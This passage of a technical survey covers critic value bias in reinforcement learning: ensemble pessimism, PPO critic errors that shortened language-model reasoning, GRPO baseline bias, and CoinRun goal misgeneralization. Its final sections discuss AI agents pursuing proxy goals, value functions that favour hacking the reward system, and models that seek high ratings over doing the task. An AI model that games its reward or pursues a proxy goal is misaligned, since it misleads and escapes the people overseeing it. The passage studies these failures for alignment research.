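4. The method subtracts its penalty of 0.2 at A, which leaves the value there 0.25 higher than it would have been without any pessimism.

Disagreement at A cannot reveal the increase of 0.45, because all the critics' estimates rose together.

The remedy is to give each critic its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), based on its own estimate. Pessimism then enters only when the actor uses the group's estimates. A critic that is 1 above the group's average at B trains on a target 0.9 above the average, and its estimate at A falls by 0.45. A critic that is 1 below the average at B moves the other way. The average at A stays the same, and if the two sources of disagreement are unrelated, the standard deviation there rises to

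√(0.2² + 0.45²) = 0.49

The penalty at A is now 0.49. It can never turn into a bonus, because a standard deviation cannot be negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy. Let C be a matrix that records how much fitting each recorded transition moves the estimate at each next state. Let δᵢ be the part of critic i's estimates that comes from its random starting weights, and σ the standard deviation of δᵢ across critics. After many updates, the penalties are

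shared targets: (I + γC + γ²C² + …) σ

independent targets: the standard deviation of (I + γC + γ²C² + …) δᵢ

A negative entry in C can make the first expression negative. To see whether this happens outside specially chosen cases, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random data and linear critics. After discarding runs that could diverge, they found a bonus for at least one state-action pair in 221 runs. Each simulation had only 25 transitions, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary training.

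Their method, MSG, gives each critic an independent target and trains the actor on the average estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. On two datasets from the largest of the test mazes, where a four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, while IQL, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

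These scores support independent targets, but they don't prove that the bonus caused the failures. Shared targets can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a route passes through 100 states, and the critics' estimates at each state have unrelated deviations with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, shared targets subtract one standard deviation at every state, for a total penalty of 10. With independent targets, the deviations partly cancel before the method measures them, and one standard deviation of the total is only 1. In a maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 would outweigh that reward.

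Sharing a target can work, since SAC-N did very well on the D4RL walking and running tasks. On similar tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared minimum over four critics matched MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed stable. In the SAC-N experiments, An and colleagues chose the number of critics to suit each environment, which may have helped SAC-N avoid such drops.

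Independent targets have limits too. MSG sometimes needed an additional CQL-style penalty, for example when the data contained only expert behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that critics cannot learn which actions are bad from data that contains no bad actions. Training 64 separate networks also ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Groups that share most of their parameters need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

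### When pessimism costs more than it saves

For online agents, underexploration can outweigh the benefit of low estimates. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied this in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, using SAC agents with very small actors, which would be useful in robots that need to make decisions quickly. They shrank the actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights but left the critics unchanged. Performance fell in every environment tested, and the critics overfitted their data.

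The data that small actors collected appeared to be a large part of the problem. When Mastikhina and colleagues trained a full-sized actor on this data, it did worse the smaller the collecting actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-sized actor's data. The small actors also chose less varied actions, and their critics' value estimates were lower.

They then replaced the minimum of the two critics with the average or the maximum. Either change could greatly improve the small actors, and in one task, which involved a hopping robot, the small actors sometimes did better than a full-sized actor trained with the minimum. The gains were smaller for agents that learned from images.

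Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the original losses mainly to underestimation. Their value estimates are weak evidence for this, because they compared small-actor agents with full-sized ones, and a worse policy has lower true values. The improvement from changing only the minimum is better evidence, though it doesn't imply that the maximum is a good general choice.

Pessimism may also be treating a symptom rather than a cause. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared it with general techniques for stabilizing neural networks. The study tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 simulated robotics tasks. These versions combined different forms of pessimism with methods such as layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and periodically resetting the network's weights.

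The general techniques usually helped more than pessimism, and adding pessimism to an agent that already used them tended to lower its performance. Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. If a network makes smaller errors, the actor has less to exploit, and pessimism mostly rules out good actions.

No technique was best on every task. Layer normalization was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did very poorly on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, where another form of normalization worked better. One method that adjusted its pessimism according to the rewards the agent earned also did well on the walking and balancing tasks.

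### Learning how pessimistic to be

Because the right amount of pessimism varies, Werge and colleagues let the agent adjust it during training. Their method, Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation, replaces the minimum with

estimate = mean of the critics + κ × their average pairwise difference

A negative κ makes the value estimate pessimistic, and a positive κ makes it optimistic. The method learns one κ for the critics' targets and another for the actor. In each batch, it checks whether the estimates that guide the actor are mostly above or below the critics' targets. If most are above, it raises the targets' κ and lowers the actor's, which brings the estimates and targets closer together. If most are below, it does the reverse.

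With ten critics and 20 updates per step, this method beat REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks. Most differences were modest, but on a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, the method scored 935 to REDQ's 109. With two critics and one update per step, it did about as well as existing methods.

The learned settings varied considerably between tasks, but they were usually pessimistic for the critics and neutral or optimistic for the actor. This pattern supports the earlier idea of using low estimates for learning and higher ones for exploration.

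Werge and colleagues proved that the bias disappears under certain conditions, including that the critics' errors are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption is partly untrue in practice, because critics that learn from the same stored experience make related errors and behave like a smaller group. The adjustment rule also compares one set of estimates with another, not with the returns the agent receives. Agreement between the two sets, like a small TD error, shows that the estimates are consistent but not that they are correct.

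### Errors that all the critics share

In *CARE-VI*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the basic limit of these methods, which is that disagreement between critics cannot reveal an error they have in common. To see why, split critic i's estimate into three parts:

Qᵢ = true value + u + vᵢ

Critic i's estimate is the true value plus an error u that all critics share and an error vᵢ that differs between critics and averages zero. Disagreement between critics depends only on the vᵢ. Averaging more critics shrinks the contribution of the vᵢ toward zero but leaves u unchanged. If the vᵢ are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum of N estimates is the true value plus u minus c(N)σ, where c(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables.

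Suppose one action is worth 5 and another is worth 4, but every critic's estimate of the worse action is biased upward by 1.5. Each critic also makes individual errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both actions. With ten critics, the expected minimum estimate is 4.69 for the better action and 5.19 for the worse one, so the agent tends to choose the worse action. With 500 critics, the expected minimums are 4.39 and 4.89. Adding critics lowers both minimums by the same amount, so it cannot correct their order.

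Zou and colleagues' method includes two safeguards. It sets a minimum level of uncertainty, so that near-perfect agreement between two critics doesn't count as certainty. It also trains a third critic to review the action that the other two favor, and caps the reviewed value at their average. They tested the method with three actor-critic algorithms on four robot tasks, with three training runs for each combination. It had the highest average return in all 12 combinations. Removing the third critic's review lowered returns by 4.3% on average.

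The third critic can catch errors that come from the other critics' random weights or from choosing and scoring an action with the same estimates. But it learns from the same stored experience and the same targets, so it can inherit errors from either. In a simplified test of the method, Zou and colleagues made the third critic overestimate different actions than the others did. Its review works well in that situation, but in practice all the critics may overestimate the same action.

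Critics in a group are likely to share several of the errors described in earlier sections. If a log records the wrong reward for replacing an engine, every critic will learn it. If the critics have the same design, a reward for moving up in a maze can raise all of their estimates for "up" in similar-looking states. They can also all learn from targets that combine choices no single policy could make together. In each case, the critics could agree closely on a wrong value.

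Disagreement among critics can therefore show where the data and training leave an action's value uncertain, but not where they lead every critic to the same wrong estimate. It also doesn't show whether an uncertain action is good or bad. Penalizing disagreement changes which errors attract the agent, because it lowers overestimates made by only some critics and leaves shared ones almost unchanged. To find shared errors, researchers have to compare the estimates with returns the agent actually receives, as Chen and colleagues did, but an offline agent cannot collect those returns before deployment.

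## Value bias in training language models to reason

In PPO training, errors in the critic can change how a language model writes. In one well-documented case, a biased critic led a model to give short answers, although the reward did not evidently favor them.

### How PPO scores each token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. For mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer, and every token before the last one gets a reward of 0. Designers normally leave out discounting, so if a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the true value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

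To determine which tokens helped, PPO uses a critic to estimate the value V before and after each token. With no discounting and no reward until the end, the TD error δₜ at state sₜ is the change in that estimate. For the last token, it is the reward minus the estimate before it.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues developed, adds up the TD errors from that token to the end of the answer and gives later ones less weight:

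Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum is the token's *advantage*. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the critic's estimates before the three tokens of a correct answer are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The TD errors are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage is 0.3, which depends only on the critic. With λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, and the advantage is the reward of 1 minus the first estimate, or 0.5. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.47.

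At λ = 1, as with any full observed return, a critic's error shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. Below 1, errors at later states matter too. If e is the critic's error, the advantage is wrong by

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) [ e(sₜ₊₁) + λ e(sₜ₊₂) + … ]

The later states depend on which token the model picks, so the part in brackets can favor some tokens over others.

### A critic that rewarded finishing early

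Researchers at ByteDance ran into this problem while training Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, to write a long *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that with ordinary PPO at λ = 0.95, responses became much shorter early in training, and accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favor short responses.

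They traced the collapse to the critic's initialization. Following common practice, they had initialized it from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave lower scores to less complete text. A critic should instead predict how the answer will turn out, however little of it the model has written. Because the estimates rose as an answer grew, the TD errors tended to be positive even when the reasoning had not improved, and early tokens received the highest advantages.

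Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model came to favor early tokens and so wrote less. Their explanation leaves out a step, because a high advantage for every possible token at some position doesn't favor any one of them over the others. To see the missing step, suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right whether it finishes now or writes 400 more tokens. The critic's estimate is 0.1 now and rises by 0.001 per token to the correct 0.5.

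| Choice | True value | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 | Average advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Write 400 more tokens | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Finishing closes the gap between the low estimate and the real outcome in one step. The longer answer closes it gradually, and at λ = 0.95 the sum gives almost no weight to TD errors more than 100 tokens ahead. The model would learn to finish immediately even if that cut its chance of success to 13%. An initial error in V enters each TD error in the same form as a shaping reward, but the terms don't fully cancel because λ shrinks the later ones.

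The paper's plots support the first part of this account, showing low values and high advantages for early tokens, together with the drop in length. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Yuan and colleagues trained the critic before starting PPO, and the collapse disappeared. But this also made the critic more accurate in general, so it doesn't establish that the upward slope caused the collapse. A more specific test would be to give the critic the opposite slope, which should make answers grow longer if the account is right.

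The paper also states that removing this early training of the critic hurts performance, but its table of ablations has no such run. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, reports that without the early training the model collapsed just as with ordinary PPO, and answered directly without reasoning.

### How the final reward fades

The second fault is in the critic's training target, which in ordinary PPO is the GAE advantage plus the critic's old estimate. The reward at the end of the answer contributes to an earlier token's target with a weight that is multiplied by λ for each token in between. At λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the weight is left after 100 tokens, and reasoning answers often run to thousands. The rest of the target comes from the critic's estimates of later states. With enough updates, a table of values would still become correct, but the actor would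 learn from wrong values in the meantime.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, has a remedy for each fault:

1. *Value pretraining* freezes the language model, samples answers from it, and trains the critic to predict their observed final rewards. PPO starts only after this. In their tests, 100 steps of pretraining worked better than 50 or 150.
2. *Decoupled GAE* uses separate values of λ. The critic learns with λ = 1, so its target is the observed reward, while the actor can keep a lower λ to reduce noise.

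In the paper's introduction, Yuan and colleagues report that these changes raised accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the first figure is for a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the second for 16,000. At the shorter limit, accuracy still rose by a very large amount, from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO, a method without a critic.

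The evidence for decoupling is harder to read. A run labeled as lacking it scored 29.4%, but its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of a run in which both actor and critic used λ = 1. It may therefore not have tested a critic at 0.95 at all. VAPO's ablations are clearer on this point:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
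| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Complete VAPO | 60 |

The actor benefited from some bootstrapping. With the critic at λ = 1, VC-PPO scored 41.3% when the actor used λ = 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the actor's updates, but their derivation removes only the estimate for the current state. When the actor's λ is below 1, estimates for later states remain, and errors in them can still bias the update.

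Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested this independently, using a small model and 1,460 problems it could already solve. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 made a stable training run unstable. One cause was that the critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Another was that the critic's targets contained its own estimates, so it appeared to explain nearly all the variation in them while training remained unstable. As with a small TD error, a good fit was no evidence of correct values. Training the critic on observed rewards made learning faster and more stable.

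### Longer answers and stronger critics

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. VAPO therefore adjusts the actor's λ to the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

For long answers, the share of the final reward that directly reaches the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of length. VAPO set α to 0.05, which makes this share about two billionths. Its λ for a 10,000-token answer is 0.998, so even a λ very close to 1 can mean heavy bootstrapping. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.4, which makes the share about 8%.

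VAPO scored 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, 10 points above the best earlier critic-free method. It combined seven changes to PPO, some of them unrelated to value bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a better critic.

Even pretrained critics can estimate the value of partial answers poorly. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared a critic's estimates with the results of completing the same partial answers many times. The chance of success could change sharply within an answer while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. *SPPO* (2026) found that a critic distinguished between answers only near their end.

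Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute part of the difficulty to the standard critic's design, which reads a partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass. Enlarging such critics from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters barely reduced their errors. A *generative critic* writes out its reasoning first, then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because the value of an unfinished answer depends on which model will finish it. Without training for this task, even GPT-5 estimated values poorly.

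Shan and colleagues also tested both kinds of critic on problems unlike their training problems. The errors below are mean squared errors in the estimated chance of success.

| Problems | Difference from training | Standard critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
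| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's lead over the standard critic was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. But the standard critic was more accurate on AIME and GPQA than on its training distribution, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the errors. Values may be easier to predict on problems that the model nearly always fails. Shan and colleagues suggest that better generalization helps the critic keep up as the actor changes during training. That is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it, because it changed the problems and kept the actor the same.

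In full training runs, the model with a generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO and 50.0% for GRPO. The generative critic had only one run, while the other two methods had three each, and its training steps used about 2.1 times as much compute as PPO's. It used λ = 1, so its higher score than VC-PPO's can't come from reducing bootstrapping bias in the actor's updates. More accurate values still help at λ = 1 because they make the updates less noisy.

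### What GRPO removes and what it keeps

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no learned critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in answer i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean replaces the critic's estimate. Since no target contains a learned value, an error can't spread from token to token through bootstrapping. But credit assignment is cruder, because a sound first step gets a negative advantage if the model makes a mistake later.

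Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the group mean estimates the value of the prompt alone, so it becomes biased as the answer proceeds. This bias is much less harmful than a biased critic in PPO because the group mean serves only as a baseline. A poor fit to later tokens makes the updates noisier without favoring particular tokens.

A different bias comes from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Every advantage in these groups is zero, so the model learns only from mixed groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that in mixed groups, advantages that aren't divided by the group's standard deviation are on average too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. All eight are wrong in 43% of groups. The average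 success rate in the mixed groups is 17.6%, so the baseline makes the problem look easier than it is. A correct answer should have an advantage of 0.90 but gets 0.79 on average.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors average to zero over all groups, including the uniform ones. The shortfall for the correct answer arises because each answer counts toward its own baseline, which shrinks the average update by one eighth for every prompt. Whether the model neglects hard problems therefore depends on how the training method treats uniform groups. Yang and colleagues' correction, which gives harder prompts more weight, improved GRPO's results, but it may have helped for other reasons.

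Dividing by the standard deviation has a more obvious effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer when half the group is right. GRPO therefore reinforces the lone success nearly four times as strongly, even if it was a lucky guess. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

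### How much current training depends on critics

Most published work on reasoning now avoids learned critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers have largely abandoned them since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 model, though interest has recently revived. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise describes group baselines as the standard method, with a smaller effort to repair critics. The kind of value bias that shortened answers in 2025 is therefore a risk for only part of current training. This evidence comes from published methods and open models, so it does not show how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their closed models.

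Researchers are again using critics for *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Some attempts take far longer than others, and GRPO can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sample one attempt per prompt and use a pretrained critic as the baseline. Developers used this method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The method sets α to 1.5, so about half of the final reward reaches the first token directly, and the critic learns from observed rewards. *S3AC* (2026) reports actor-critic training of a model with 397 billion parameters.

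Agentic training doesn't require a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model stably for 6,000 updates with one attempt per prompt and the batch average as the baseline. But in *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while a simplified version of Hou and colleagues' method did better on agentic tasks.

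Wei and colleagues' experiments help explain why the results differ. Across more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but can't remove a critic's bias. On terminal tasks, where a model types commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that bootstrapped most heavily at 1,024, while the versions that relied less on the critic matched GRPO.

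They also measured the bias directly on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, by comparing each method's average update with a reference computed from about two million attempts. Every version of PPO matched the reference direction less closely than GRPO did, and the most heavily bootstrapped version got worse as training continued. They took these measurements only in simulated control tasks, so the evidence that bias also explains the language model results is the similar pattern of scores.

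Some researchers now want to rely on critics more. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note that methods for training reasoning use a λ very close to 1, compared with about 0.95 in earlier PPO training on human preferences. Their method uses λ = 0 for some problems. The model writes 10,000 more tokens of an unfinished proof, and the critic's estimate at that point replaces the final reward, so the model doesn't have to finish every proof. The method beat GRPO's best score on olympiad problems while using 2.5 times less computation to generate text.

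The method relies on the critic for a problem only after the critic's estimates have matched real outcomes on that problem. In one test, Wen and colleagues removed this check and used the critic on every problem once its average error was low. The model's score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over the next ten steps, while a comparable run that kept the check reached 15.3%.

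## Critics that value the wrong thing in new situations

A critic can be accurate in every situation the agent trained on and still be wrong in new ones. The training data don't reveal the error because several value functions fit them equally well. The clearest evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues' study of an agent that ran past a coin. They examined the agent's critic as well as its behavior and found that the actor and the critic had learned different things.

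### What the CoinRun critic valued

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, 10, for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it, without further learning, on levels with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

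The researchers tested what the critic had learned by comparing its average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A correct critic would assign zero value to a level with no coin, since it offers no reward.

They then let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped just left of the wall or come back.

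The reward was for the coin, the critic valued the wall, and the actor moved right. Other accounts of the experiment often don't distinguish what the critic valued from what the actor did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives its goal as "go to the end of the level". Both descriptions fit the agent's behavior when the wall is solid, but only "move right" also predicts what it did when the wall wasn't solid.

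Because of this disagreement, a critic may be a poor guide to its agent's goal. One can infer from a Q-function the reward for which it would be optimal, but an actor trained on a critic's estimates may not be optimal for that reward. An observer relying on the CoinRun critic's values would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

### Ambiguous data, not inflated estimates

In training, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so a critic could predict returns equally well from either. Maximization bias doesn't explain the result, because PPO's value targets don't take a maximum over actions. Bootstrapping isn't needed to explain it either, since a critic trained on complete observed returns could also have predicted them equally well from the coin or the wall.

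The best evidence that the data were responsible comes from changing them. Langosco and colleagues kept the reward and the algorithm the same but placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. The agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the tests, and more random placement helped further. Even without any randomly placed coins in training, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

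The experiment doesn't show whether the critic caused the actor's behavior. The critic didn't choose actions on the test levels, but it may have influenced what the actor learned in training. With the study's settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the coin's reward had only about 0.5% of its full weight in the advantage estimate for an action taken 100 steps earlier. Actions early in a level therefore got most of their credit from changes in the critic's estimates. If those estimates rose as the agent moved right, each step to the right would have tended to get a positive advantage, which would explain why the actor learned to move right instead of learning to reach a particular place. However, an agent without a critic might have learned the same habit, because successful episodes consisted largely of moves to the right. Langosco and colleagues didn't train such an agent.

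Another of their tasks shows how a value can be right in training and wrong afterwards. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and was worth nearly as much as the reward inside. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the detour lowered its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues didn't examine the critic in this task, but an agent that still valued each key as it had in training would behave this way.

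### Why actors and critics learn different features

The actor and critic in CoinRun disagreed even though they shared most of their network, possibly because they need different information. Suppose two levels look the same at the start except for their backgrounds, but the goal is 20 steps away in one and 100 in the other. The best first move is the same in both, but with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the starting values are 0.82 and 0.37. A critic can distinguish the levels at the start only by their backgrounds, which don't help the actor choose a move.

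*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identified this asymmetry in Ninja, another Procgen game. It argues that when the actor and critic share a network, the features the critic needs can make the policy depend on irrelevant details and fail on new levels. Its method, which uses separate networks, set a record on Procgen.

A critic can also memorize its training levels. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduced this by delaying the critic's updates relative to the actor's, which kept value estimates low early in training. The agents then did better on both training and new levels. The low estimates seem to have helped by discouraging memorization, whereas designers usually want them to protect against overestimation.

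*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured what the actor and critic networks encode once they are separated. The actor's features came to carry more information about which action had led from one state to the next, and its features for successive states had less in common. The critic's features changed in the opposite way. Some disagreement between actor and critic is therefore normal. But these three studies were about how well agents play new levels, and didn't test what an agent pursues when the coin and wall are in different places.

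### Tests that separate four failures

An agent that does the wrong thing might have a bad reward, a bad critic or a bad policy, and each needs a different repair. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well on that reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Similar comparisons can distinguish the other failures.

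| Failure | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Ask the designer to judge outcomes that earn a high reward | The designer rejects some of them |
| Misgeneralizing reward model | Compare the model's scores with fresh human judgments, on cases like its training data and on new ones | The scores match the judgments on familiar cases only |
| Value bias on familiar states | Start from states seen in training, run the policy that the critic is supposed to evaluate, and compare returns with estimates | The estimates are consistently too high or too low |
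| Goal misgeneralization | Create situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute require different behavior, and score the agent on both | The agent does poorly on the intended goal and well on the substitute |

A reward model that misgeneralizes is also misspecified in the new cases, so the second test shows where a bad reward came from. For value bias, the size of the average error matters less than whether the error differs between the agent's options.

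The last test has to rule out incompetence, since an agent that gets stuck also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does this by comparing how well two explanations fit the agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on simulated paths through a grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, its negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the goal explanation fit much better. When a policy could follow only one route and otherwise moved at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better.

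Their definition also requires the agent to receive a low reward in the new situation, but they never specify what counts as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. *CoinRun* (2023) avoids a threshold by defining an agent's goal as misgeneralized if the agent maximizes some other reward R′ in both the training and test environments, and doing so maximizes the true reward only in training. This definition is precise but hard to satisfy, because trained agents rarely maximize anything exactly.

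*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals can also occur together. Suppose the designer of a coin-collecting agent also wants it to leave crates intact, but the reward doesn't penalize breaking them. On a new level, the agent might smash the crates and miss the coin. A penalty for broken crates would fix only the first problem, and moving the coin around in training would fix only the second.

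An error in the critic can hide an error in the reward model. If the reward model gives a high score to an exploit that the agent has never tried, a critic that undervalues the exploit will keep the agent away from it. The agent then behaves well because the critic is wrong, and correcting the critic would make its behavior worse. Value bias can also preserve the ambiguity that leads to goal misgeneralization. If the coin and the wall are separated only in an area that the agent undervalues and therefore avoids, it won't get the experience that would show which one earns the reward.

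### Whether a value function should agree with the reward

Steven Byrnes treats the value function as central to alignment. His post *The technical alignment problem* defines inner alignment as agreement between the value function and the reward. By this definition, the CoinRun critic was not inner aligned on the new levels.

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect such failures. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards, as in CoinRun. If an agent is caught every time it lies, for example, a penalty for lying looks the same in the data as a penalty for getting caught. TD learning can also credit the wrong cause. A person punched by one identical twin may become nervous around the other. Byrnes thinks the problem is especially severe for very capable agents, because they can think of plans unlike anything they have experienced, and a value function is most likely to be wrong about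 such plans.

Byrnes's definition of inner alignment suits the agents he has in mind, which use the value function to choose between plans. In a PPO agent, the critic may not match the reward, and the actor may not do what the critic rates highly, so inner alignment in Byrnes's sense isn't enough. Alex Turner has cited the CoinRun result as evidence that policies and value functions diverge in practice. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could make an agent's goal misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

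One reply to Turner is that a policy can be consistent with some value function even if that function isn't the one in the component labeled "critic". For example, the CoinRun actor behaved as if being further right were always better. Turner answers that such a function has to predict behavior in advance, which is also the standard for an effective goal. "Further right is better" partly meets this standard, because it describes the actor's behavior on ordinary test levels and also predicts that the actor will go through the wall.

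Byrnes also identifies a problem with wanting value and reward to agree perfectly. A value function that predicts reward perfectly will give a very high value to a plan to hack the reward system and set the reward to its maximum. If the value function doesn't predict this, it is inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that developers should judge each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, even if it makes the value function less accurate. On this view, the distinction between inner and outer alignment is a good starting point, but the two problems may not have separate solutions.

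Turner rejects the more basic assumption that trained agents try to maximize reward. He argues that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot becomes more inclined to put trash in bins, but not automatically more inclined to get the button pressed. The CoinRun agent fits this account, since it pursued something that had regularly accompanied reward. But it is only a partial test, because the agent could not get the reward without the coin and so had no chance to show a preference for the reward itself.

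Turner's critics reply that this depends on how closely the reward tracks the task. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that works out what will get the highest rating can nearly always score slightly higher than one that just does the task well. Training would favor the model that aims for the rating. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reasoning about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

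### Goals left over from earlier training

What an agent pursues also depends on what it learned before its current task. Brown and Young trained most of their maze agents in two stages of three million steps, with a different object as the goal in each stage.

In their preferences between objects, the agents usually generalized by shape more than by color. They kept valuing features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agents learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

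Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and the agent learns all features equally easily.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
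| Red crosses, then red rings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red rings only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the agent starts the ring stage with a value of 2 for "red", so it needs only 2 more, which it divides between "red" and "ring". The value of "cross" doesn't change. When the agent later chooses between a red cross and a red ring, it picks the cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only red rings.

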